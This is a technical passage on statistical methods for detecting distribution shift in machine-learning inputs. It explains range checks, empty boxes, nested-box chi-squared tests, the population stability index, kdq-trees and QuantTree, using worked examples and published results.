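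For Iris, the formula gives 78%, which is too high to be useful. The earlier count for uniform samples, which gave about $10^{16}$ possible boxes, leads to a tighter limit. A box is empty only if at least 142 flowers fall outside it. If the box has probability $q$, this happens with probability at most $(1-q)^{142}$. Multiplying by the number of boxes and setting the result to 5% gives a limit of 25% for Iris. The same method reduces the limit for Cover Type to 0.045%.

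An engineer with little data can avoid the problem by searching only part of the data. Suppose the search uses 100 of the 150 flowers, and none of the other 50 falls in the box it finds. Those 50 flowers did not influence the choice of box, so the simple calculation applies, and the probability that a flower falls in the box is at most 5.8%, with 95% confidence. The same test works for a list of boxes if the engineer counts the held-back samples that fall in any of them.

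### Inputs that pass both checks

A low false-alarm rate is easy to achieve, since a monitor that accepted everything would have no false alarms. The range check comes close to accepting everything when a shift stays mostly inside the range. Suppose a feature is normally distributed and the training data has 10,000 samples. The largest is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the whole distribution moves up by one standard deviation, only 0.2% of inputs exceed the training maximum. If it moves up by three, a drastic change, 20% do.

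More data makes the check less sensitive. With a million samples, the maximum is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, and a shift of three standard deviations moves only 3% of inputs past it. This is partly reasonable, since a model trained on more extreme samples may handle more extreme inputs. But a single sample can extend the range even if the model learns nothing from it. The check also misses a sensor stuck at a plausible value, because its readings stay within the range.

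The range check also misses a broken dependence between features, as in the faulty altimeter example. Suppose someone builds artificial inputs by taking each feature from a different, randomly chosen training sample. Every value occurs in the training data, so the range check accepts all of these inputs, including impossible ones. The empty boxes catch some of these inputs. In the Iris dataset, one species has short, narrow petals, and the other two have longer, wider ones. A third of the flowers have petals narrow enough for the largest empty box, and two-thirds have petals long enough, but no flower has petals that are both. Among the artificial flowers, about 22% (1/3 × 2/3) fall in the box. The rest pass unless other stored boxes contain them.

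The fraction of the empty space that the boxes cover depends on the shape of that space. In the earlier example of two scaled features that never differ by more than 0.1, the empty space is two triangles, one on each side of the diagonal strip that contains the data. The largest box that fits into a triangle covers half of it. With $k$ well-chosen boxes per triangle, a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the empty space remains uncovered, so it takes 18 boxes to cover 90% of it and 198 to cover 99%. Just keeping the largest boxes from a long search would cover less, because many of them would be near copies. It is better to add the box that covers the most new space each time.

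With more features, there are far too many small gaps to list. An input can fall in one of them, far from any sample, while still being within the range and outside every stored box. Storing more boxes also adds false alarms, because each new box may contain a small part of the distribution.

### Ranges cut at quantiles

Ignoring the most extreme values at each end keeps a few outliers from widening the training range. If the bounds for each feature are the $r$-th smallest and $r$-th largest training values, an ordinary input falls outside the bounds for a given feature with probability $2r/(n+1)$, by the same ranking argument. Over $d$ features, the false-alarm rate is at most $2rd/(n+1)$.

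With 10,000 samples and $r = 50$, the range leaves out 0.5% of the data at each end. For the normally distributed feature, the upper bound drops to about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and a shift of three standard deviations puts 66% of inputs outside the range, up from 20%. But the false-alarm rate rises to 1% per feature, which may add up to 10% over ten features. More data doesn't lower this rate if the engineer keeps cutting the same share of samples.

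A larger $r$ makes the false-alarm rate more predictable, though. Li and Liu give the distribution of the share that Wilks's limits cover, which implies that the false-alarm rate for one feature typically varies between training sets by about 70% of its average when $r = 1$, but by only 10% when $r = 50$.

The engineer can use $r = 5$ to keep the total at 1% for ten features. With 1,000 features, even the full range needs about 200,000 samples before the formula gives 1%. Neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly related, so the actual rate for images may be much lower than the formula gives, and the engineer has to measure it.

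Cutting equal numbers of samples from both ends makes the interval longer than necessary if a feature is skewed. *Smallest Nonparametric Tolerance Regions* (Di Bucchianico, Einmahl and Mushkudiani, 2001) instead uses the shortest interval that contains a given number of samples, or the box with the smallest volume when there are several features. In simulations with 300 samples, aiming to cover 90% of the distribution with 95% confidence, the average length fell from 3.31 with classical intervals to 2.73 for an exponential distribution, and from 28.4 to 14.6 for a distribution with a much heavier tail. However, the method's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. For a normal distribution, the intervals covered at least 90% of the distribution in 92.2% of simulations with 300 samples and 90.5% with 1,000, instead of the intended 95%.

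Ignoring a few more samples can also considerably reduce confidence in an interval's coverage. Di Bucchianico and colleagues calculate that, with 100 samples, a classical interval containing 97 of them covers 90% of the distribution with 97.6% confidence, compared with 67.9% for an interval containing 93.

Li and Liu object to choosing the shape in advance, because a badly chosen one can grossly misrepresent the data. They rank samples by depth, a measure of how central a point is, and keep the deepest ones, so the region follows the shape of the data. One of their depth measures counts how many of the triangles formed by the samples contain the point. With more than two features, it uses the equivalent higher-dimensional shapes. Checking a single new iris this way would involve about 592 million shapes, compared with eight comparisons for a box. Another of their measures needs less computation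 and corrects for linear correlation, but it produces ellipsoids, so the shape is again fixed in advance.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of the training data fits the data more closely than the training range does. In the example with the diagonal strip, the hull excludes nearly all of the 81% of the square where no sample can occur.

The ranking argument shows that a hull can give more false alarms than a box. A new sample is outside the hull of the other $n$ exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all $n+1$, so the false-alarm rate is the expected number of corners divided by $n+1$. For a box, at most $2d$ samples can be the only one at a bound, however large the data set is, but the number of corners of a hull has no such limit.

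The hull can fail completely with only two features. If all samples lie on a circle, each one is a corner of the hull, so the hull rejects every new sample however much data there is. With 150 training samples, the training range rejects at most 4/151 of new samples on average, or 2.6%. The same circle shows that convex polygons have infinite VC dimension, because a polygon can pick out any subset of points on it. Blumer and colleagues prove that no learning method can have a distribution-free guarantee for a family with infinite VC dimension.

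With many features, ordinary data behaves much like the points on the circle. If the data has 100 independent, normally distributed features with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance of a sample from the centre averages 100, so a new sample lies about 10 away. Along the line from the centre through the new sample, the positions of the training samples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability that a given position exceeds 10 is about $10^{-23}$. Even among a million training samples, almost certainly none lies as far along the line as the new one. A flat boundary then separates the new sample from all of them, so it is outside the hull. The hull check therefore rejects practically every ordinary input, while the training range check rejects at most 0.02% on average.

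This agrees with Balestriero and colleagues' argument about high dimensions, and means that being outside the hull does not indicate a shift in such data. Di Bucchianico and colleagues' results for convex regions cover only two features, because their proof method fails with three or more. Limiting the number of flat sides makes the VC dimension finite again and restores a guarantee, but someone then has to choose where the sides go. A box has $2d$ sides whose directions are fixed in advance, so only their positions have to come from the data.

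## Comparing a batch of inputs with the training data through nested boxes

A shift can be obvious in a batch even if most inputs stay inside the training range. With 10,000 training samples, the range check flags few additional inputs when a normally distributed feature moves up by one standard deviation. But the same shift raises the share of inputs outside the interval holding the middle 80% of the training data from 20% to 40%, which is easy to detect by counting.

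Ashmore and Hill's batch test does this counting with nested boxes. The engineer chooses a starting point in a densely sampled part of the input domain and grows a box around it equally in all directions until it holds 20% of the training data. The engineer then keeps growing the box to get larger ones that hold 40%, 60% and 80%. It makes sense to let a side stop when it reaches a face of the unit cube while the others continue, since a box that started near a face might otherwise never reach 80%. The four boxes divide the input domain into five regions: the innermost box, three rings between neighbouring boxes, and everything outside the largest box.

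A program can calculate the box sizes directly instead of growing the boxes step by step. A box reaches a sample when its half-width equals the sample's largest difference from the starting point on any one feature. The program can calculate this number for every training sample, sort the results, and read off the four half-widths. It then calculates the same number for each operational input to find its region. For the drone, the engineer needs to store only 13 numbers: four coordinates, four half-widths and five counts. If several samples have the same largest difference, a box may not hold exactly 20% of the data, but this does no harm because the test uses the actual counts.

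### The chi-squared test

Suppose there are 1,000 training samples, 200 in each region, and a batch of 200 operational inputs with 25, 30, 40, 45 and 60 in the five regions. Under the null hypothesis of no shift, the best estimate of each region's share comes from pooling the two sets. The innermost box holds 225 of the 1,200 items, or 18.75%, so the expected number of operational inputs there is 18.75% of 200, or 37.5. In general, the expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. With $O_{ij}$ for the observed counts and $E_{ij}$ for the expected ones, the test statistic is

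$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

| Region | Training, observed | Training, expected | Operation, observed | Operation, expected | Contribution to $X^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost box | 200 | 187.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 5.00 |
| First ring | 200 | 191.7 | 30 | 38.3 | 2.17 |
| Second ring | 200 | 200.0 | 40 | 40.0 | 0.00 |
| Third ring | 200 | 204.2 | 45 | 40.8 | 0.51 |
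| Outside the last box | 200 | 216.7 | 60 | 43.3 | 7.69 |

The contributions add up to about 15.4. Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $(2-1)(5-1) = 4$ degrees of freedom. The p-value is then $(1 + X^2/2)\,e^{-X^2/2}$, which gives 0.004. The last column shows that half of the statistic comes from the surplus outside the last box and most of the rest from the shortage in the innermost one, so the operational inputs have moved away from the starting point.

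The p-value means that if there were no shift, a statistic of 15.4 or more would occur in about one batch in 250. A p-value of 0.004 doesn't mean that a shift is 99.6% likely, although Ashmore and Hill describe the test as a way to find the probability that the two distributions differ. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 batches are shifted and the engineer raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.004. Even if the test detects all ten, the other 990 batches produce about four false alarms, so about 29% of the alarms are false.

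The chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation when counts are small. Emory University's *Independence and Homogeneity of Proportion Tests* advises against the test unless every expected count is at least 5. With a fifth of the data in each region, this requires a batch of about 25 inputs.

### Ashmore and Hill's trials

Ashmore and Hill tried the test on Iris, Pen Digits and Cover Type. Batches drawn at random from the training data did not routinely raise alarms, but two kinds of artificial batch did. In one, every feature value was random. In the other, they drew each feature's value from the training data separately. They acknowledge that these trials are extremely simple, and they describe the results only in words, without alarm rates.

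When the values are drawn separately for each feature, each feature keeps its own distribution and only the relations between features change. A test applied to one feature at a time can't detect this change, however large the batch.

For example, suppose two scaled features are always equal and spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a start at (0.5, 0.5), the boxes have half-widths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the two features become independent, a box with half-width $r$ holds a share $(2r)^2$ of the inputs, so the five regions hold 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36% instead of 20% each. A batch of 200 with these shares gives a statistic of 54 and a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. The outer regions gain inputs because a large difference from the start on either feature is enough to put an input there. In the training data, a sample that is close to the start on one feature is also close on the other,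 but once the features are independent, many inputs are close on one and far away on the other.

It is unclear how often real shifts are of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues compared joint tests with tests that handle one dimension at a time, and were surprised that the one-dimensional tests did about as well. But the shifts they tested, such as noise, rotation and missing classes, mostly changed the individual dimensions too.

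### Shifts that leave the counts unchanged

The test reduces each input to its largest difference from the starting point, so it ignores the direction of that difference. If the starting point is (0.5, 0.5), the inputs (0.75, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5) always fall in the same region. Suppose the training data is uniform over the unit square, but in operation inputs come only from the half where the first feature is at least 0.5. By symmetry, 20% of the inputs still fall in each region, so the test would not detect the shift even with a batch of a million.

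A second starting point at (0.25, 0.5) solves the problem here. Its innermost box spans roughly 0.03 to 0.47 on the first feature and holds a fifth of the training data, but no operational inputs would fall inside it.

Heller and Heller (2016), in *Multivariate tests of association based on univariate tests*, prove that such blind spots are rare. If two distributions differ, the distances of their points from a centre also have different distributions, for every centre except a set with zero volume. In the example, the exceptional centres are the points on the line where the first feature is 0.5. However, the theorem applies to straight-line distance and a test that compares the whole distribution of distances. Five counts can still match when inputs have moved within a ring. A centre very close to an exceptional one may also require a very large batch to detect the difference.

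Ashmore and Hill call the choice of starting point essentially arbitrary, but they had good results with dense regions, which give smaller and more local inner boxes. However, if the data forms a single symmetric cluster, the densest point is its centre, and a shift that mirrors the inputs through that point changes none of the counts. It is therefore better to add a few starting points away from the centre.

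With several starts, the engineer gets several p-values and more chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For five starts at an overall level of 0.05, at least one p-value must be 0.01 or lower to signal a shift. The worked example's p-value of 0.004 meets that limit, but would miss the limit of 0.0025 for 20 starts. The correction is stricter than necessary here because all the tests use the same batch and their results tend to agree. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) notes that the correction loses power when tests are dependent.

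Heller and Heller also suggest a permutation test, which avoids this loss. The engineer takes the largest statistic over all starts, shuffles the labels "training" and "operation" many times, and checks how often the shuffled data gives a statistic at least as large. The boxes don't change, so each shuffle requires only new counts.

### Boxes fitted to the samples they count

The 2018 procedure builds the boxes from the training samples and then counts those same samples, so each region always contains 200 of them. But the chi-squared test assumes that these counts vary randomly.

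Fitting the boxes to the training data matters little if the engineer chose the starting point without looking at the data. The innermost box holds exactly 20% of the training samples, but the true probability of an input falling in it is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 samples. If the box were fixed in advance and had a true probability of 20%, the share of training samples in it would vary by about the same amount, so the test still allows for about the right total uncertainty.

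The 20% is an estimate, however, so the test must account for sampling error in the training data as well as in the operational counts. If the test treats the 20% as exact, then with 200 inputs per batch and 1,000 training samples, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms in about 9.5% of batches. QuantTree, a partition method described in *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018), also uses fixed expected shares, so its thresholds must account for the same error.

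Choosing the densest spot as the starting point causes a bigger problem, because that spot tends to have extra samples by chance. New inputs then fall in the innermost box less than 20% of the time, even without a shift.

To avoid this, the engineer can split the training data at random, use one half to choose the starting point and the boxes, and count only the other half. If the samples are independent, the held-out counts then vary as the test assumes. Rabanser and colleagues also separate the two steps, fitting their methods for reducing dimensions on training data and running the tests on separate data. Splitting the data leaves fewer training samples to compare with the batch. If the 500 held-out samples in the example fell evenly into the five regions, the statistic would drop from 15.4 to 13.1 and the p-value would rise to 0.011.

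Holding out data would also have made Ashmore and Hill's first trial more informative. The trial drew its batches from the training data, and such batches resemble that data more closely than new ones would. If a batch contains 200 different samples out of the 1,000 that the test counts, a nominal 5% test raises an alarm only about 0.7% of the time. The low number of alarms in the trial is therefore weak evidence about how the test behaves on new data.

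### Batch size

If the shares in the worked example were the true shares, a test at the 5% level would detect the shift in about 90% of batches of 200 inputs, 63% of batches of 100, and 19% of batches of 25. The minimum of 25 is enough to make the p-value roughly correct, but it leaves little chance of detecting anything except a drastic shift.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how detection of simulated shifts in two image datasets improves with batch size. One of their tests closely resembles the nested-box test, because it applies a chi-squared test to the number of images that a classifier assigns to each of ten classes. It detected 22% of the shifts with 100 images and 57% with 10,000. Tests on the same classifier's probabilities detected 47% and 79%, respectively. The difference suggests how much information a test can lose by reducing each input to one of a few categories.

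Very large batches have the opposite problem, because a change too small to matter can give a tiny p-value. Suppose the training data and the batch each contain 100,000 items, and the five shares change from 20% each to 19%, 19.5%, 20%, 20.5% and 21%. The p-value is below $10^{-12}$, although hardly anyone would retrain a model over such a change. Rabanser and colleagues found a real example in MNIST. Most people assume that its standard split into training and test images is random, but the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The p-value for this difference was $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, yet their check for harmful shifts classified it as harmless. An engineer should therefore look at the size of the change as well as the p-value.

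A larger batch can't make up for a small training set. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) prove an upper limit on the detection probability of monitors that compare a stream with a fixed reference sample and make no assumptions about the distribution. With 1,000 reference values from a normal distribution, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations and a total false-alarm probability of at most 5%, their formula gives a detection probability of at most 47%, even for an endless stream of inputs. The limit exists because more inputs add no information about the training distribution, even though they eventually determine the stream's own distribution exactly.

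### Repeated tests

A deployed monitor runs the test repeatedly. If it tests 100 separate windows at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it raises about five false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is over 99%. Setting the level for each window to 0.05% keeps the overall probability below 5% for those 100 windows, but not for an unlimited number. As Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working*, any test with a fixed sample size will eventually raise a false alarm on an unlimited stream. In Farran's experiments, KSWIN, a sliding-window detector, raised an alarm before any change had happened in about 97% of 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 unshifted inputs. KSWIN ran with its default settings, which an engineer could have made stricter.

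Overlapping windows complicate the calculation. If the monitor tests the latest 200 inputs after every new input, two consecutive tests share 199 inputs, so false alarms come in long runs. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) warns that overlap compounds the problem of multiple tests. But according to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), treating the tests as independent makes the actual time to the first false alarm longer than planned, and the detector may be so strict that it misses real shifts.

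Newer methods control the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on each input. Suppose each bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the input falls outside the last box and by 0.875 otherwise. Without a shift, an input has a 20% probability of falling outside that box, so the expected factor is $0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 1$, which makes the bet fair. If every bet is fair in this way, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% probability of ever raising a false one. If 30% of inputs start to fall outside the last box and the training set is large, the wealth takes a little over 100 inputs to reach 20 with this bet.

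The bets are fair only if the monitor knows each region's probability, and the training data gives just an estimate. Kuang and Xia solve this exactly. Suppose the boxes come from 999 held-out samples, with half-widths at the 200th, 400th, 600th and 800th smallest values. If there is no shift and $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ operational inputs fell in region $j$, the next one falls there with probability

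$$\frac{200 + N_j}{999 + t}$$

This probability is 20% for the first input. After the 200 inputs of the worked example, the probability for the region outside the last box is 260/1,200, or 21.7%, the same as the pooled share in the chi-squared table. Earlier inputs in a region raise its probability because they are evidence that its true share is larger than the training data indicated. The starting point has to be fixed before anyone looks at these 999 samples, which is another reason to split the data.

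Someone still has to choose which changes such a monitor bets on. Kuang and Xia's basic version bets that inputs will rank higher or lower than the training data on average. It almost never detected changes that moved inputs from the middle of the ranking towards both ends equally. A second version, which bets on such changes, nearly always detected them within 1,000 inputs. The chi-squared test doesn't require this choice because it responds to any change in the five shares.

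A long period without a shift can also slow a betting monitor, because the monitor may lose wealth on bets before the shift and have to win it back. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the initial wealth among many bettors who start at different times, so that one of them starts shortly after the shift with its share intact. After 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary inputs, their monitor detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier monitors did. They also prove that if the total probability of a false alarm has a fixed limit, the detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

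### Correlated inputs

All these calculations assume that inputs are independent, but readings from the same drone flight are not. At ten readings per second, a batch of 200 covers only 20 seconds. Suppose the batch is in effect 20 independent readings, each repeated ten times. The counts then vary far more than they would with 200 independent readings, and a test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary batches would do so on about 90% of them.

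Other change detectors have the same problem. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) reports that statistics assuming independence were substantially inflated compared with those from methods that correct for correlation. In simulations in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), correlation could make an unadjusted detector raise alarms constantly. The paper recommends applying the detector to the part of each reading that earlier readings don't predict.

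For the drone, a simpler solution is to treat each whole flight as one unit. With 20 training flights, the engineer can build and count the boxes on ten, then calculate the statistic for each of the other ten. If the flights are independent and conditions haven't changed, a new flight has a 1/11 chance of having a higher statistic than all ten comparison flights. Raising an alarm when this happens gives a valid false-alarm rate of about 9%, without any assumption about the readings within a flight. To reach 1%, the engineer would need 99 comparison flights.

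### What to do after an alarm

Ashmore and Hill accept that using only a few boxes discards much potentially useful information. They suggest using the test by itself or as a trigger for a slower, more detailed analysis. When the test is used as a trigger, some false alarms are acceptable because each one adds only the computing time of the second analysis. A missed shift is worse because the second analysis never runs.

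Rabanser and colleagues describe one possible second analysis. They train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from operational ones, and pick out the inputs it most confidently identifies as operational. A person labels these, and the engineer checks whether the deployed model gets them right. In one test, the training and operational images showed objects from opposite ranges of angles. The method detected the shift, but the model's accuracy had not suffered. Labelling takes work, but in their experiments they could approximate the model's accuracy well with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labelled examples than there were inputs.

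## Histogram and tree partitions for detecting shift

The nested-box test reduces a batch to five counts that depend on all features at once. Companies that monitor tables of data often compare one histogram per feature instead. *popmon* (Brugman, Sostak and colleagues, 2022) describes one such program from ING Bank. The program divides incoming data into time slices, such as weeks, and compares each feature's histogram in every slice with a reference histogram.

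A histogram stays small no matter how much data goes into it. Histograms with the same bins can be added together, so if some of last week's records arrive late, the program adds their counts to last week's histogram. For a feature with no known limits, the program creates new bins as new values appear, so values outside the training range remain visible.

The engineer has to choose the reference. Brugman and colleagues recommend a fixed reference for a trained classifier, because the classifier's performance depends on how closely the inputs resemble its training data. A reference made from the last ten slices avoids alarms when prices rise only because of inflation, but it can miss a slow drift that takes the inputs far from the training data.

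### The population stability index

One common measure of the difference between two histograms is the population stability index (PSI). If bin $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the training data and a share $q_i$ of the operational inputs, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. An empty bin would make the index infinite, so programs usually add a small number to each count.

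The batch of 200 inputs from the nested-box example had shares of 0.125, 0.15, 0.2, 0.225 and 0.3, against 0.2 each in the training data. The five terms are 0.035, 0.014, 0, 0.003 and 0.041, which sum to 0.093. A common rule of thumb is that values below 0.1 count as stable, so this batch would not raise an alarm, even though the chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.004.

The two results don't conflict, because only the index estimates the size of the change. For small changes, multiplying the index by $nm/(n+m)$, where $n$ is the number of training samples and $m$ is the number of operational inputs, gives roughly the chi-squared statistic. Here that gives $0.093 \times 166.7 \approx 15.5$, compared with the exact value of 15.4.

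The false-alarm rate of a fixed 0.1 threshold therefore depends strongly on batch size. With 1,000 training samples, five equally filled bins and 25 inputs, the index averages about 0.16 without any shift, and roughly two-thirds of ordinary batches exceed 0.1. The batch needs about 105 inputs to lower this rate to 5%, or about 200 with ten bins. The earlier example with 100,000 items on each side had a p-value below $10^{-12}$, but its index is only 0.001. It makes sense to act on an alarm only when the p-value is small and the index is large.

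popmon can also derive its limits from the reference data's own variation. It calculates a summary such as the mean for each time slice, and measures how many standard deviations a new slice lies from the average of the reference slices. This allows for ordinary differences between weeks, which a chi-squared test on individual records ignores. The summaries needn't be normally distributed for the limits to mean something, since Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most a ninth of the values lie three or more standard deviations from the mean.

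Separate histograms for each feature can't detect when a dependence between features breaks. popmon can build joint histograms for chosen pairs of features, but a regular grid over all features quickly has far more cells than samples as features are added, as with the fixed bins used to measure coverage. Partitions that adapt to the data avoid this by making small cells only where there are enough samples.

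### kdq-trees

Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*, build such a partition, which they call a kdq-tree, by repeatedly cutting boxes in half. They cut the unit cube through the middle of the first feature, then cut both halves through the middle of the second, and so on through the features in turn. They stop splitting a box once it holds fewer than a set number of samples, 100 in their experiments, or once all its sides reach a minimum length. No cell is more than twice as long on one feature as on another, and the number of cells grows at most in proportion to the number of features and the number of samples.

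To compare two windows of data, they count the samples of each in every cell and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_v p_v \log_2 \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

where $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the shares of the two windows in cell $v$. They add 0.5 to each count first, so that no share is zero. The population stability index is the sum of this divergence in both directions, apart from the base of the logarithm.

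The divergence is rarely zero even without a shift, and how large it gets by chance depends on the data. Dasu and colleagues estimate this by resampling. They draw two artificial windows from the cell shares of the first window, calculate the divergence between them, and repeat this 500 times. They set the threshold at the value that only 1% of these divergences exceed. To filter out brief fluctuations, they raise an alarm only after the real divergence has stayed above the threshold for a run of consecutive inputs equal to 5% of the window size.

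They tested the method on streams of five million points with a change every 50,000 points, using windows of 10,000. In one stream, two normally distributed features kept their means and standard deviations, but their correlation changed by 0.1 to 0.2 each time. One histogram per feature would have missed all 99 changes. Dasu and colleagues then added features that never changed:

| Features | Detected in time | Detected late | Missed | False alarms |
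|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 89 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | 84 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 83 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 65 | 12 | 22 | 6 |

One likely reason for the decline is that the tree runs out of samples before it has cut every feature. If 10,000 samples were uniform over ten features, most boxes would fall below 100 samples after seven cuts, and three features would remain uncut.

### QuantTree

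QuantTree, from Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues (2018), in *QuantTree*, fixes the share of training data in each cell instead of the positions of the cuts. The engineer chooses the number of cells $K$ and usually gives each a share of $1/K$. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Choose a feature at random, and choose its low or high end at random.
2. Cut off the set share of the training samples at that end. The region beyond the cut is a finished cell.
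3. Repeat with the remaining samples and the remaining region.
4. When $K-1$ cells are finished, the region that is left becomes the last cell.

Suppose the algorithm divides 1,000 drone readings into five cells. It might first cut off the 200 readings with the lowest heights, say those below 30 feet. From the other 800, it might cut off the 200 with the highest airspeeds, say above 40 knots. The second cell is then "height above 30 feet and airspeed above 40 knots". Every cell is a box, though it may be unbounded in some directions. Sorting a new input into its cell takes at most four comparisons.

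The batch test counts the inputs in each cell. If the batch has $m$ inputs, of which $y_k$ fall in cell $k$, and $\pi_k$ is that cell's set share, the statistic is

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{(y_k - m\pi_k)^2}{m\pi_k}$$

### Why one set of thresholds fits all data

As with nested boxes, the true probability of each cell differs slightly from its preset share. Boracchi and colleagues prove that the distribution of these differences is the same for any continuous data distribution.

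The first cell holds the $L$ lowest of $N$ values of some feature. If we replace each value with the probability that a random input has a lower one, the new values are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was, and their order doesn't change. The cell's probability is therefore the $L$-th smallest of $N$ uniform random numbers. Its average is $L/(N+1)$, and its distribution depends only on $L$ and $N$.

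The remaining $N-L$ samples are independent draws from the distribution outside the first cell, so the same argument applies to the next cut and every later one. It doesn't matter which features the algorithm picks or how they are related. In Tukey's terms, each cell is a group of statistically equivalent blocks. Given the cell probabilities, the counts in a batch follow a multinomial distribution. The distribution of $T$ without a shift therefore depends only on the number of training samples, the batch size and the set shares.

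An engineer can find the threshold by simulation without using the real data. The simulation draws $N$ random numbers between 0 and 1, builds a one-dimensional QuantTree, draws a batch, calculates $T$, and repeats. Boracchi and colleagues did this 2.5 million times for each combination of settings. For 4,096 training samples, 32 cells and batches of 64, the threshold at the 5% level is 46, slightly above the 45.0 from the chi-squared table. The difference grows when the training set is small relative to the batch. For 1,000 samples, five cells and batches of 200, the threshold should be about 11.4 instead of the table's 9.5.

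The proof requires independent inputs and continuous features. If many samples share a value, a cut can't separate them, and one cell may get far more than its share of the samples. Boracchi and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to data sets with many repeated values. Noise could also break the ties in a yes-or-no feature, but cuts between samples with the same original value would then be meaningless.

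### Results and the kernel version

Boracchi and colleagues tested QuantTree on pairs of normal distributions with 2 to 64 features and on four real data sets with artificial shifts. The simulated thresholds kept average false-alarm rates below the intended 5%, while thresholds from the chi-squared table gave higher rates with the smaller training sets. QuantTree also detected more shifts than partitions that grouped points around random centres or placed cuts to model the density.

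Detection became harder as the number of features grew, even though the overall difference between the distributions stayed the same. This decline isn't specific to boxes. Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2016), in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, call it detectability loss and study it for detectors that monitor the logarithm of each input's probability density under the training distribution. For a normal distribution with $d$ features, this logarithm has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$ across ordinary inputs. If a shift moves its mean by the same amount whatever $d$ is, detecting the shift takes about 32 times as many inputs with 64 features as with two.

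QuantTree can also miss shifts when there are many features, because it makes only $K-1$ cuts. With 16 cells and 50 features, the 15 cuts use about 13 different features on average. If a shift affects only one feature, and that feature is independent of the others, about 74% of trees can't detect it. An engineer can build several trees and correct for multiple tests, as with several starting points for nested boxes. An engineer can also rotate the data with principal component analysis (PCA), but then the cells are no longer easy to read.

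In *Kernel QuantTree*, Stucchi, Rizzo and colleagues (2023) split the training samples by distance instead of by cuts on single features. Their algorithm chooses a training sample as a centre, splits off a preset share of the samples, those nearest to it, and repeats with another centre. They show that the distribution-free property still holds when any function that turns an input into one number replaces the randomly chosen feature. Nested boxes are a special case, in which the number is the largest difference in any feature from a fixed starting point. Thresholds simulated for QuantTree therefore also work for nested boxes, provided the starting point doesn't depend on the samples being counted.

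Stucchi and colleagues compared the methods using 4,096 training samples, 16 cells and batches of 128. The table gives the AUROC for some of their data sets, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The Mahalanobis version corrects distances for correlation between features, and the weighted version also allows for several clusters.

| Data set | Features | QuantTree | QuantTree after PCA | Kernel, Mahalanobis | Kernel, weighted |
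|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean measurements (El Niño) | 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Protein structure | 9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Credit card transactions | 28 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Insect wing beats, third temperature change | 33 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Particle physics | 50 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Only the insect data contains a real shift, caused by a change in temperature, and it is also the only dataset on which rotating the data made QuantTree worse. For the other datasets, Stucchi and colleagues created shifts by moving all the data in a random direction. Some of these shifts were so easy to detect that they didn't reveal differences between the methods. On two subsets of Cover Type, every version in the table reached 1.00.

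QuantTree without rotation had false-alarm rates between 4.80% and 5.04% on all 14 data sets, against a target of 5%. A detector that modelled the training data as a mixture of normal distributions reached 13%. Giving each cell an equal share of the training data doesn't by itself guarantee good detection. *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning* (2020) uses clustering to make such cells. Its method also kept false alarms close to 5%, but its AUROC on the credit card and particle data was only 0.51.

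The proof for the kernel version treats the distance functions as fixed, but the algorithm chooses its centres and estimates correlations from the same samples it counts. This seems to have little effect on the Mahalanobis version, whose false-alarm rates stayed between 4.80% and 5.02%. The weighted version reached 7.4% on a data set with 48 features. Stucchi and colleagues attribute this to a poorly estimated mixture model and recommend the Mahalanobis version in such cases.

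### Versions for continuous streams

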